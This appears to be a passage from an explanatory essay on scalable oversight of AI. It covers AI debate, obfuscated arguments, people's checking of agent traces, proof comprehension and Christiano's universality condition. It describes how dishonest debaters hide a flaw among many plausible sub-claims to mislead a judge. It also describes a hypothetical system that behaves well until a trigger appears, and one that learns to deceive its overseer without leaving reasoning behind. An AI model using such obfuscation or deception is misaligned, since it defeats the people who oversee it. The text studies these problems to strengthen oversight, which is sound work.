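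A worker can't answer the general question "Is anything missing?" from the record of a tree, because the fire station isn't in it. The worker needs the original question, a rough idea of what the others have covered, and knowledge of the city that isn't on any page. Shi and colleagues found that explanations of each subtask did not stop people from following a wrong model, which suggests that a reminder of the overall aim is not enough by itself. They list as open questions which tasks people can usefully divide and how to preserve the aim of oversight when dividing them.

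Asking many people helps here. If each of a hundred reviewers has only a 5 per cent chance of thinking of the fire engines, and they think independently, the chance that at least one does is more than 99 per cent. But a majority vote would discard that reviewer's answer, as it discarded right answers about Colombian law, so somebody has to read each suggestion and decide whether it matters. The city can check the point about fire engines by phoning the fire station. But if a reviewer suggests that ten papers rest on the same doubtful theory, finding out whether the theory is true may take longer than writing the papers did.

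## Can a checker find the flaw in a long argument that hides it?

When developers train an AI system on people's approval, a false argument that people believe earns the system as much reward as a true one. The people checking the argument may also know less than the system that wrote it. One proposal is to give them a second, equally capable system that earns reward for showing that the first is wrong.

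*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out rules for a debate between two AI systems. Each answers the same question, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most useful true information, and one system's win is the other's loss. The systems choose their own answers, so both may give the same one.

Suppose one system recommends closing the old bridge to lorries and the other calls the bridge safe. The second system attacks the claim that the beams hold only 100 tonnes. The first cites page three of the inspection report, and the second replies that page three describes a different beam. The judge reads page three and decides. The systems never discuss traffic or cost, because the second would have attacked those claims if they had been weaker. The debate follows one path through the tree of claims, which the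 judge treats as evidence about the rest. Similarly, someone who can't assess a single move in a game of Go can still learn from the final score which player is stronger.

Debate relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues called an empirical matter. In their one experiment, a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9 per cent of the time when an honest program and a lying program took turns choosing them.

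A debate can also shrink a long argument by repeatedly halving it. Suppose a system states how many primes there are below a million, and how many are below half a million. If the total is wrong, the count for one of the halves must be wrong too. The opponent says which half, the first system splits that half again, and after twenty rounds the judge only has to check whether a single number is prime. But the opponent has to know each time which half contains the error. Irving and colleagues assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always know.

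### A flaw that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports what happened when people debated physics problems, such as ones about icebergs and a ball on a string. The judges had passed a critical reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they could not simply work out the answers. At first the dishonest debaters evaded questions or used words ambiguously. New rules required debaters to make explicit claims and let an opponent question a teammate of the speaker, who had read the debate only up to the disputed statement. That questioning made it hard for the speaker to change a word's meaning later.

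The dishonest debaters still had a method that these rules didn't stop. They began with the answer they had to defend and looked for a related sub-claim that was probably true if the answer was right and about 50 per cent likely if it was wrong. They argued that the sub-claim was true and that it implied the answer, then defended each claim in the same way. After many rounds, they had either arrived at something true or collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

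An example in logic shows why the opponent gets stuck. Let F be a false claim, and let A be a statement that neither side can settle. The dishonest debater asserts "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, it is the second, and if A is false, it is the first, since logicians count an "if" statement as true when its first half is false. The debater then splits each assertion in two using another unsettled statement, which gives four assertions, one of them false. After seven rounds there are 128 assertions, and still only one is false. The opponent knows that the argument fails, but any particular assertion has less than a 1 per cent chance of being the false one.

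Factoring large numbers is a more familiar example. A quick test can show that a number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater can still claim that the number has no prime factor below some point X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent can't always tell which. If they could, they could find the factors, which nobody can do in a reasonable time for some large numbers. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might notice something odd about this argument, but they could not find such a sign in the physics arguments.

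Experts often know that something is wrong before they know where. An engineer who has inspected hundreds of bridges may be sure a calculation is wrong because the answer doesn't fit what she has seen. Her confidence may be well founded, but it doesn't come from a chain of steps she could show a judge. Barnes and Christiano believed that experts are justified in being 90 per cent confident far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument a layperson could check.

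### A hundred sub-claims that each look 99 per cent safe

Now take an argument with 100 sub-claims, all of which have to be true for the conclusion to follow. A judge may face either of two versions:

| | Honest argument | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| False sub-claims | None | One, and neither side knows which |
| What the author claims | All 100 are true | All 100 are true |
| What the opponent claims | Each is 99 per cent likely to be true, but one of them is false | Each is 99 per cent likely to be true, but one of them is false |
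| What the judge finds by checking one at random | It is true | It is true 99 times out of 100 |
| Right verdict | Accept | Reject |

The opponent is lying in the first version, and the author is lying in the second. In the second version, the opponent can rate each of the 100 sub-claims at 99 per cent and the conclusion at zero without contradicting itself, because exactly one sub-claim is false. A judge who starts out undecided and finds that one sub-claim is true should become 50.25 per cent confident in the argument. Finding 50 different sub-claims true should raise that to 67 per cent, and reaching 95 per cent takes 95 of the 100.

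Honest arguments in the physics debates looked much like this. Barnes and Christiano expanded less than half of each of two honest trees, and each tree already had roughly 20 to 30 claims. In one tree, the largest disagreement at the end of a branch was between about 100 per cent and 96 per cent. Judges often had to be at least 99 per cent confident in a claim to favour the honest side, which is probably too much to ask. Ought's judges disagreed widely even about single steps in an argument about a film review.

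A reader suggested that the honest debater should start a new debate about whether the argument was misleading in this way. One of the researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater's suspicion might rest on an intuition about physics problems that no judge could check. The researchers had not systematically tested whether fresh experts could find the flaws. The debates therefore show that such arguments arise naturally, but not how often they would succeed.

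Amplification has the same weakness. If someone splits a question into sub-questions that the model can't answer, the tree may return a wrong answer and still look just like a good tree until somebody expands all of it.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it has many flaws. They had no fix for other arguments. Later theory has mostly worked out what these two kinds of argument require.

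### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a method in which one system writes out its complete argument in steps small enough for a person to judge one by one. The opponent reads all of it and names one step as wrong. A person checks only that step, and the result decides the debate. The method is "doubly efficient" because the honest system needs little more computing than the task takes, and the person does very little work. The honest system can win even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power.

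A flaw cannot hide here because every step is written down, and the opponent can read them all and predict how a person would judge each one. Whoever wrote the 128 assertions would have to justify each one with steps that a person could check, and would eventually have to write down a bad step.

This requires a complete argument that people can check and that is short enough for a system to write out. If the system's confidence is like the experienced engineer's, there may be no such argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left this case open. They also assumed that both systems predict human judgement very accurately, and asked what would happen if the human judgements were wrong on some questions.

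People's judgements also vary. In one of the paper's examples, a system reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to leave out any with a clear flaw. It states the probability that a person would see a flaw in a particular study, such as 75 per cent. If the opponent objects, many people look at that study, and the system wins if close to 75 per cent of them see the flaw. Small misstatements can pass this test and add up over many steps to a different conclusion, so the method also requires that errors this small not change the conclusion.

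Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use a number K to limit how much the conclusion may depend on such errors. If the probability of each judgement changes by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer may change by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgements the method needs grows with K².

If the judgements are independent, K is at least 63 for the argument with 100 sub-claims, because lowering the probability of each sub-claim from 100 to 99 per cent lowers the probability of the conclusion from 100 to about 37 per cent. Checking the one disputed step could then take thousands of times as many judgements as it would if K were 1, so it would be easier to check all 100 steps. The paper's opening example is a legal contract in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. Every clause in such a contract has to be right, so when people's judgements vary, the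 method helps least with the kind of document that motivated it.

### Making the author find the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, shift the burden of finding the flaw to the author. A debate goes like this:

1. One system, the prover, splits its claim into sub-claims.
2. The other, the estimator, states how likely the sub-claims are to be true, including how their errors are linked.
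3. The prover picks a sub-claim and says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat this with the chosen sub-claim until a person can judge what is left.

The prover earns a reward proportional to the size of the estimator's error if it is right about the error's direction, and receives a penalty if it is wrong. In the earlier rounds, it can also earn smaller rewards by catching estimates that don't fit the previous ones.

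In the obfuscated argument, the estimator can give each of the 100 sub-claims a 99 per cent chance of being true and add that exactly one is false. Suppose the prover picks a sub-claim and says the estimate is too low, and a person immediately judges whether the sub-claim is true. The prover gains 0.01 if it is true, which happens 99 times out of 100, and loses 0.99 if it is false. On average the prover gains nothing, because neither it nor the estimator knows where the flaw is.

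An honest prover whose 100 sub-claims are all true does hardly any better. It earns 0.01 every time, so a dishonest estimator loses almost nothing by calling a true conclusion false. The method therefore rejects both arguments, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as erring on the side of safety. An honest prover has to find another argument for the same conclusion that depends less heavily on each sub-claim.

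They define this requirement, called stability, with a number ρ (the Greek letter rho). If each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability of ρ times ε, however the errors are linked. In the table, ε is 1 per cent:

| Argument | Wrong sub-claims needed to overturn it | ρ | Highest chance that the conclusion is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 100 sub-claims must be true | 1 | 100 | 100 per cent |
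| Most of 99 studies support a drug: 50 do | 1 | 50 | 50 per cent |
| Most of 99 studies support a drug: 66 do | 17 | About 4 | About 4 per cent |

A stable argument can still rest on weak evidence. If ten studies all use the same faulty gauge, most of them may have to fail before the conclusion changes, but each has the same large chance of being wrong, so a low ρ offers little protection against error.

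The guarantee also requires an honest prover to be able to answer every sub-claim correctly. The estimator's workload can grow very quickly with the number of sub-claims in a single split, so an argument with 100 of them would need several smaller splits. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but nobody could run the procedure it uses to build one, because that procedure requires the true answers. The proof establishes only that training rewards correct answers on most questions, not that the judge will reach the right verdict on each one. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

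### Objecting to a fragile argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets the opponent win by showing that an argument is too sensitive to errors in its sub-claims. Otherwise, the opponent picks a sub-claim and the debate continues there. Suppose a system falsely claims that most of 99 studies support a drug, and names 66 as supporting it. At least 17 of those 66 claims must be false, so an opponent who picks one at random has about a one in four chance of finding a false one, and a more than 99 per cent chance after 20 tries. If the system names only 50 studies, one false claim could be enough to overturn the result, so the opponent can object that the argument is too sensitive.

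Unlike prover-estimator debate, this method gives a guarantee for each question, and honesty is the best strategy for both sides whatever the other does. It still fails for arguments that depend on every sub-claim. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do substantially better using only people's verdicts, without information about how they reach them. If 100 sub-claims must all be true and neither side can locate the flaw, someone has to check on the order of 100 of them.

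The difficulty remains without an opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses a single system that has to prove its answer to the judge. According to Li and colleagues, this works if the result still holds when some judgements are wrong, or if the judgements follow a special mathematical pattern.

Scientific conclusions that rest on many independent studies may meet the stability condition. Mathematical proofs don't, since one false step can invalidate a proof, but a program can check a proof written in a formal language. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most important problems belong to one of these two groups. The bridge closure belongs to neither, because it could fail if the load, the traffic or the cost were wrong, and its top step is a value judgement that no program can check. This matters little when the tree is small enough for one person to read.

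*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) questions the starting assumption, made in most of this work, that an AI system's main advantage over people is in computing. Its advantage probably lies more in having learned facts that people have not. Barnes and Christiano had made a similar distinction between knowledge from step-by-step reasoning, which debate can examine, and knowledge from patterns in data, which is mostly what the experienced engineer has.

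### What experiments have tested

Experiments have given debate some support. An early experiment found that debate did not make judges more accurate, but a later one using the same reading questions found that it did, according to the summary in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). The later researchers thought the results differed because their debates were longer and their judges could ask questions but could not read the story. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges are more accurate with two systems debating than with a single AI adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time.

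*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training through debate made models less likely to earn high scores without doing what their developers wanted. It leaves to future work the tasks that have no automatic check, where overseers need the most help.

The reading experiments provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments, because an honest debater who has read a story can usually point to the passage that settles the question. Against an obfuscated argument, the honest debater has nothing to point to. A better test would use questions that debaters can answer reliably but whose answers they can't easily explain, and would reward dishonest debaters for building long arguments.

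### What the judge has understood

*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about this research, expresses the hope that each answer people rely on will come down to a case where a person "fully understood why that answer is correct". In the theory's examples, the judge can reach the right verdict with much less understanding than that, if all the conditions hold. In one example, a system has written a large change to a computer program, and the debate narrows to which version of a software library the program uses. The judge looks up the version without reading the rest of the code.

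Irving and colleagues imagined two systems disputing a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. One system says a particular step is the first mistake. The two narrow the dispute until they agree on three statements about objects called functors and disagree only on whether a fourth follows. A judge who knows some basic mathematics can see that it does without knowing what a functor is. Irving and colleagues expected this to make readers uneasy, and they were unsure whether people can reliably judge such steps.

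Such a judge may have very good reason to trust the verdict. But this depends on the opponent having been capable enough to find a flaw and trained to win, and on the argument not being too fragile. The judge can't learn these things from the disputed step and has to rely on whoever designed the contest. In the bridge debate, the judge has read page three of the inspection report and can explain which beam it describes. If the haulier then asks why lorries can't cross one at a time, the judge has no answer and can only ask the two systems to debate the question.

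## Does reading every step make a person understand the result?

The judge in a debate reads only the disputed step, but a mayor with a free hour could read all thirteen workspaces of the bridge tree in order. Limited context would then no longer keep her from seeing the whole decision. Researchers have tested people in similar positions, including users who check the full record of an AI agent's actions and mathematics students who read a complete proof. Many of them could not tell whether the result was right, or say how the steps led to it, even with every step in front of them.

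### Checking what an agent did

AI agents that carry out tasks in a web browser for a user usually leave a trace, a list of their actions with reasons, summaries and screenshots, so that the user can find mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find mistakes using these traces. Each study used Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft, and had 12 participants who worked at a large technology firm and had some experience with AI agents.

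In the opening study, participants had the agent do three jobs at once: put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Participants could edit the agent's plan or take over the browser, but 1 of 9 completed pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations were still wrong.

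The mistakes were easy to overlook. In six of the aquarium calculations, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Nine of the twelve participants complained that the record was wordy, repetitive or hard to break into meaningful parts. One saw that the agent was not using the official website and said "I'm just gonna trust it."

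Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried summaries, which they made by hand. Twelve people, eight of them from the opening study, used these to judge finished answers. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation text explained the answer and linked to screenshots. A specification listed what a correct answer required, ticked off what the agent had done according to its trace, and set out the assumptions it had made. Participants could also open the full trace at any time.

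| | Flowchart | Citation text | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that people judged correctly | 9 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 15 of 23 |
| Right answers that people judged correctly | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average time per answer | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |

The flowchart focused most on the process, and its readers caught the fewest errors. Six participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". When a plan is sensible, readers can miss a mistake in carrying it out. But people also had trouble following the work without the process. Readers of the specification went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart, and one found the context "very torn apart". This evidence is tentative because each summary came with its own three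 questions, some of which may have been harder than others.

The last study combined the specification with the full trace, so readers could click a requirement to go to the relevant action and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

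| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People rejected wrong answers faster with the new interface, but they did not catch more of them. They made two more correct judgements overall because they rejected fewer right answers. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it than they were with the other interface. These figures are uncertain because there were so few participants, and the gain in speed could be due to chance. Many participants also redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces.

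The ticks probably explain part of the extra confidence. The researchers placed them according to the agent's trace, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text. One participant, wondering whether the agent had searched thoroughly, said "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." The trace doesn't show pages that the agent never opened. A mayor who reads all thirteen workspaces has the same problem with the fire station.

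### Reading a proof from start to finish

These studies measured whether people found errors, which a person can do without understanding much else. Researchers in mathematics education have measured understanding more directly, using proofs in which every step is valid and written out. Mejia Ramos writes in *Assessing the comprehension of mathematical proofs at the undergraduate level* that even mathematics majors have great difficulty learning from the proofs they study.

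One proof these researchers use shows that there are infinitely many triadic primes, which are primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Suppose the four smallest, 3, 7, 11 and 19, were the only ones. Multiplying 4 × 7 × 11 × 19 and adding 3 gives 5,855. None of the four divides this number, because dividing it by 7, 11 or 19 leaves 3, and 3 does not divide 4 × 7 × 11 × 19. Since 5,855 is odd, all its prime factors must then leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. But the product of such numbers also leaves a remainder of 1, and 5,855 leaves 3. So 5,855 must have a triadic prime factor that is not one of the four, and it does, since 5,855 is 5 × 1,171 and 1,171 is a triadic prime. The same argument works for any finite list.

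A reader can check every sentence of this proof without knowing why the recipe leaves out the 3. With the 3 included, the final number would be a multiple of 3, so a prime on the list would divide it. Someone who sees this can adapt the proof to primes that leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 6, by using 6 in place of 4 and leaving out the 5. Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehending Structured Proofs*, put that question to 98 advanced mathematics students at leading American universities who had just read the proof. About 40 answered correctly.

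In 2012, Mejia Ramos and several colleagues proposed a test that measures these abilities separately. Three of its seven parts cover the lines of the proof: what the terms mean, why a claim follows, and how two lines are related. The other four cover the whole proof, and ask the reader to recognise a good summary, apply the method to another problem, follow the argument through an example, and say what a component is for. This last ability is close to what most of Poincaré's readers wanted.

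Someone who checks only the individual lines of a proof can miss that it proves the wrong thing. Suppose a student is asked to prove that if the square of a whole number is even, the number is even. The student writes: "Let n be even, so n = 2k. Then n² = 4k², which is even." Every line is correct, but the argument proves the converse, that even numbers have even squares. *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* (Hodds, Alcock and Inglis, 2014) reports that several earlier studies found that some undergraduates accept such arguments.

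### Rewriting the proof or training the reader

In 1983 Uri Leron proposed writing proofs in levels, with the main ideas at the top and the details below. Many teachers liked the idea, but hardly anyone had tested it. Fuller and colleagues had 300 students read a proof in either its ordinary version or one structured in levels, then answer questions without looking back. Some read the proof about triadic primes, and others a calculus proof that a certain equation has no solution except zero.

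| What students had to do | Calculus, ordinary | Calculus, structured | Primes, ordinary | Primes, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better summary | 63% | 76% | 67% | 74% |
| Apply the method to another problem | 61% | 53% | 45% | 38% |
| Explain the role of a claim or why it holds | 85% | 84% | 54% | 40% |
| Connect the proof to a diagram or example | 69% | 78% | 91% | 63% |

Only two of these differences are statistically significant. The structured version made students better at choosing a summary of the calculus proof but worse at following the prime proof through an example. The first result is unsurprising, since a structured proof opens with a summary, and the results give no evidence that students could do more with the proof than recognise its summary. In interviews, five of six students complained that structured proofs jumped around. The summaries seemed to help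 mainly when students already knew the methods, as most did for the calculus proof.

Another team had added highlighting and recorded explanations to a proof on a computer, but students who read that version did no better than students who read the plain text. The team suspected that ready-made explanations gave students less reason to produce their own.

Hodds and colleagues trained readers in a method called self-explanation instead of changing the proof. After each line, students ask themselves whether they understand its ideas, why the author has used them, and how they connect with other lines or with what they already know. The training took about 20 minutes and included no feedback.

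In their first experiment, 76 mathematics students at Loughborough University either had this training or read about the history of right-angled triangles. All of them then read the prime proof, commenting aloud on each line, and took a test with two questions for each of the seven parts while the proof was still in view. Trained students scored 18.2 out of 28 on average. The others scored 14.2, about half the marks, even though they had just commented on every line. Trained students also gave about twice as many real explanations while reading.

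A second experiment tracked the eye movements of 28 students. After training, students looked longer at what they read and moved between lines more often, as professional mathematicians do. The trained students scored 7.6 out of 10, compared with 5.6 for the others. In the third experiment, 107 students had 15 minutes for the booklet during ordinary lectures. The effect was smaller, at about 0.4 standard deviations compared with 0.95 in the first experiment, but it had shrunk only slightly when students were tested on a new proof 20 days later.

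Hodds and colleagues reported only total scores, so we can't tell whether the training improved understanding of the lines, of the whole, or of both. They used totals because students who did well on some parts of the test tended to do well on the others, and a statistical analysis suggested that the test measured a single ability. In *Comparative Judgment and Proof*, Davies (2020) asked for summaries of proofs and had mathematicians judge them. The summaries' scores correlated with comprehension of the lines, and Davies left open whether comprehension has separate dimensions.

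Outside mathematics, the evidence is mixed on whether self-explanation produces a lasting grasp of the whole. Matuschak's reading notes, *McNamara*, describe a 2004 trial with 42 people in which self-explanation training helped readers who knew little about the subject answer questions about what the text said, but not questions that required them to connect ideas. Matuschak suspects that the trial may have been too small to show an effect on the second kind of question. In an experiment with 199 students learning statistics, Ryan and Koppenhofer (2022) found that self-explanation helped students learn the material but not retain it.

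### Why people overrate their grasp

Fuller and colleagues also asked their students how well they felt they understood the proof. About three quarters of those who read the calculus proof gave the highest rating, as did about half of those who read the prime proof, with hardly any difference between versions of either proof. Some students overestimated their understanding. Of those who read the ordinary calculus proof, 72 per cent said they understood it fully and 61 per cent could apply its method elsewhere, so at least 11 per cent gave the highest rating but failed that question.

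Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 that people overestimate how well they understand everyday devices, such as a zip. They asked people to rate their understanding of a device and then write out step by step how it works. When people rated themselves again, their ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. They thought it arose partly because people mistake seeing a device's parts for knowing how the parts work together. If so, a trace that displays every action might strengthen the illusion.

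The drop in ratings has held up in later research. In 2021, Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio reported replications of an experiment that had applied the method to political policies. People again reported less understanding after trying to explain how a policy would work, but unlike in the original experiment, their opinions did not become more moderate.

People can also feel that they understand something because others do. In 2016, Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb described invented natural phenomena to participants, telling some that scientists had fully explained the phenomenon and others that scientists had not. Nobody received an explanation, but people rated their own understanding higher when they believed that scientists understood the phenomenon. The effect disappeared when participants read that the scientists were keeping their explanation secret. A mayor may likewise feel that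 she understands the beams because she knows that an engineer has checked them and that she could phone the engineer.

Such confidence is reasonable in ordinary life, where people rely on experts all the time. It misleads her only if she thinks it means she could answer the haulier herself, or if no expert has put the steps together either.

### When approving becomes a habit

Overseers often have to approve each step as well as read it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that constant requests for approval can lead to habit, fatigue and superficial consent. They offer no data from users on this point, but a simple example shows how it could happen. Suppose an agent asks for 200 approvals a day and 199 of the actions are harmless. Someone who clicks "yes" without reading is right 99.5 per cent of the time and saves a lot of work, so almost every approval makes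 reading seem unnecessary.

Shi and DiFranzo therefore want agents to make fewer, better-timed requests. They think an agent should ask before an important change that is hard to reverse, such as a payment, when it is very uncertain, or when the action affects people other than the user. They examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents and found that 37 clearly described how to monitor an agent's actions, while only 6 clearly showed where a person could step in. The documents may leave out controls that exist, so these counts only measure what developers and researchers publish.

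In the bridge case, the mayor might get one request before the city issues the closure order instead of thirteen along the way. That would keep her from getting into the habit of clicking "approve". But the single request is much harder to answer well, because it covers the whole decision and she would need to understand the steps without having approved each one.

### Where reading the steps does help

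This doesn't mean that people should skip the steps. The students Hodds and colleagues trained read the same lines as the others and did better on the test. The result also gives some support to the view that a person who has really followed every step has nothing left to understand, since students who understood the individual lines well tended to do well on the rest of the test.

It also helps to know where an argument is going. Dee-Lucas and Larkin (1990) ran three experiments with 70 undergraduates on texts that present a principle and its proof, reported in *Organization and Comprehensibility in Scientific Proofs, or 'Consider a Particle p....'*. Texts that put the proof first, as is usual in science, were harder and gave readers a less complete picture than texts that began with the principle. The workers who rated scenes of a film also did better with a summary of the whole film.

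In the cases that went well, readers knew what the steps were for and already had some of the background they needed. The self-explanation students also had to work out the connections for themselves. Proofs suit this work unusually well, as Hodds and colleagues point out, because nearly every line follows from earlier lines and accepted results, so a competent reader who looks for the connections can find them. An agent's trace is longer than the nine-line prime proof, and many of its actions are choices among several reasonable options. In the aquarium trace, for example, no earlier step implied that the family lived outside Washington State.

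The mayor could still read the bridge record in the same way. When she reached the figure of 80 tonnes, she would stop to ask why the worker had looked for the heaviest load at one time, and what made up that load. These questions would probably lead her to the haulier's idea of sending lorries across one by one. They would lead her to the fire engines only if she already knew that the fire station and the hospital are on opposite sides of the bridge.

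## Can the person at the top learn the rest by asking questions?

The mayor will never know the whole bridge record, but she may not need to if she can ask about any figure in it and get a good answer within a minute. She could ask what made up the 80 tonnes, or who uses the bridge besides lorries. People rely on a good accountant in this way without learning tax law. Christiano's plan for overseeing AI depends on questions like these, with copies of the AI answering most of them. The plan can work only if the answers include all the relevant information the system has.

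### Knowing what the system knows

The forum contributor jessicat (2016) pointed out in *Informed oversight* that overseeing an agent that is trying to maximise a reward can be difficult even for someone smarter than the agent. Suppose an AI has to write an original story and copies one from an obscure book. The overseer may judge stories better than the AI, but hasn't read that book and can't search every library, so the copy gets a high score. Informed oversight means finding out everything the AI knows about how good its proposed action is.

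In 2019, Christiano proposed a condition called universality that would make this possible. An overseer is universal if its beliefs are at least as good as any beliefs that someone could reasonably ascribe to the system it oversees. The overseer's own beliefs are the answers it gives when asked. The system might not answer honestly, so Christiano also counts as its beliefs whatever an outsider could infer from its behaviour or inner workings. Suppose a program that plans repairs puts extra bolts on one beam, and would not have done so if the beam were sound. An outsider can reasonably ascribe to it the belief that the beam is weak, even if its report never mentions the beam.

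Christiano defines "at least as good" by whom an observer would trust. Write 𝔼 for the mayor's expectations, 𝔼ᴬ for the overseer's and 𝔼ᶜ for the system's. From her point of view, the overseer's beliefs dominate the system's if, for every quantity X and any information Φ about 𝔼ᴬ and 𝔼ᶜ,

𝔼[X | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼ᴬ[X] | Φ]

(Christiano adds some technical limits on X and Φ.) Let X be the load the beams can hold. If the mayor learns that the overseer's estimate is 70 tonnes and the system's is 100, she must expect 70. If she learns only that the system's estimate is 100, her estimate must equal whatever she now expects the overseer's to be. So nothing she learns about the system's beliefs gives her a reason to disagree with the overseer.

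No fixed overseer could do this for every possible system, since there is always a more sophisticated system. Christiano therefore lets the overseer become more powerful as the system does, and possibly use the system's inner workings as a hint. He hoped the overseer would need to be only slightly more powerful than the system.

### Why universality would be enough, and what is missing

If an overseer meets this condition, a short argument shows that the mayor can rely on the system it trains:

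1. The overseer scores each action by how good it expects the results to be.
2. The trained system picks the action with the highest score. If it recommends closing the bridge instead of installing traffic lights, the overseer expected the closure to turn out better.
3. The mayor trusts the overseer's expectations over her own and the system's, so she should also expect the closure to turn out better.

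The argument assumes that the system still picks the highest-scoring action after training ends. A system might behave well until it reads that someone has factored a particular enormous number, and then do something terrible. Nobody can factor that number during training, so the trigger never occurs there. An overseer who knows everything the system knows could still miss the problem, because the system may not yet "know" that it will behave differently. Christiano suggested training a second system to search for descriptions of situations in which the first would misbehave, such as "you learn that someone has factored the number". The second system would not need to find the factors to describe that situation.

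A related gap appears when a system's bad intentions no longer involve any thinking. *Nuances with ascription universality* (Hubinger, 2019) describes universality as a kind of honesty, in which a system's explicit beliefs contain as much information as any other beliefs ascribed to it. Suppose that during training a system works out how to deceive its overseer, and further training replaces that reasoning with a fixed list of the responses it produced. An outsider would probably not ascribe beliefs to a list, so the finished system could count as honest. The overseer therefore has to be universal with respect to the whole training process.

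Christiano considered several overseers that might meet the condition, including debate between perfect debaters and versions of HCH, the imagined tree of people consulting copies of themselves. He thought none of them was plausibly universal without some further mechanism, but he was fairly hopeful about systems that reason in ways people recognise. If a program predicts well by making deductions from a few assumptions, the overseer can follow the same deductions, see that they fit the past data and conclude that the assumptions are probably true.

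Christiano was more worried about reasoning that works but that people would not recognise. In his example, a program makes forecasts by filling in a large table of numbers according to a mathematical rule. Each row stands for some fact about the world, but nothing in the program states which one. The overseer would have to work out what the rows mean and whether to trust them, perhaps without any argument for the rule that a person could follow. Christiano hoped this would not be much harder than finding the program, but called his reasons speculative.

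The definition is also unfinished, because Christiano couldn't say exactly which ways of ascribing beliefs are reasonable, only that the hard work must not happen in the ascription itself. Universality depends on whose point of view is used. Christiano might consider a debate universal if he were the judge, but if Alice were the judge, he would consider it universal only if he believed that she knew everything he knows.

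An overseer that is universal from the mayor's point of view must know what she knows, including where the fire station and the hospital are. But if neither she nor the system knows that fire engines use the bridge, the overseer can be universal from her point of view without knowing this either.

Universality would give the mayor warrant to adopt the overseer's verdict, even if she had heard only the word "close". She could then build an understanding by asking which figure matters most and what would change the result. An hour of this might teach her as much as the councillor knows. The overseer can take thousands of facts into account when it scores an action, but it can mention only a few in an hour's conversation. The mayor has to either think of the right question or rely on the overseer's judgement of what she would want to hear.

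### How much should one worker see?

For Christiano, the overseer is itself a team, and its members each see part of the material. William Saunders, who later worked on Ought's film experiment, distinguished two versions of this team in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018). A high-bandwidth worker has between 15 minutes and a day, and reads as much as possible in that time. A low-bandwidth worker can only read messages from a fixed set, and passes on anything longer without looking at it. Christiano had guessed that a set of 100 million possible messages would probably be safe, and that a set of 10³⁰ would probably be unsafe. Saunders gave a sense of how little that allows:

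| What the worker reads | With 10⁸ possible messages | With 10³⁰ possible messages |
|---|---|---|
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| A grey-scale picture | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Typical English allows more words because earlier words make the next ones easier to guess, so most possible sequences almost never occur. In the bridge tree, the top worker reads the question and three answers, 41 words in total. By Christiano's guess, even that is probably too long to be safe.

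A message can corrupt the worker who reads it, for instance through blackmail or a misleading philosophical argument, and that worker can pass the attack on to others, much as some messages spread up a tree because they persuade people. If the set of possible messages is small enough, researchers can check in advance how a worker responds to each one. They could even write all the responses into a table and use it instead of the worker, which would also make the worker easy to imitate. Nobody could do this for everything a person might read in a day.

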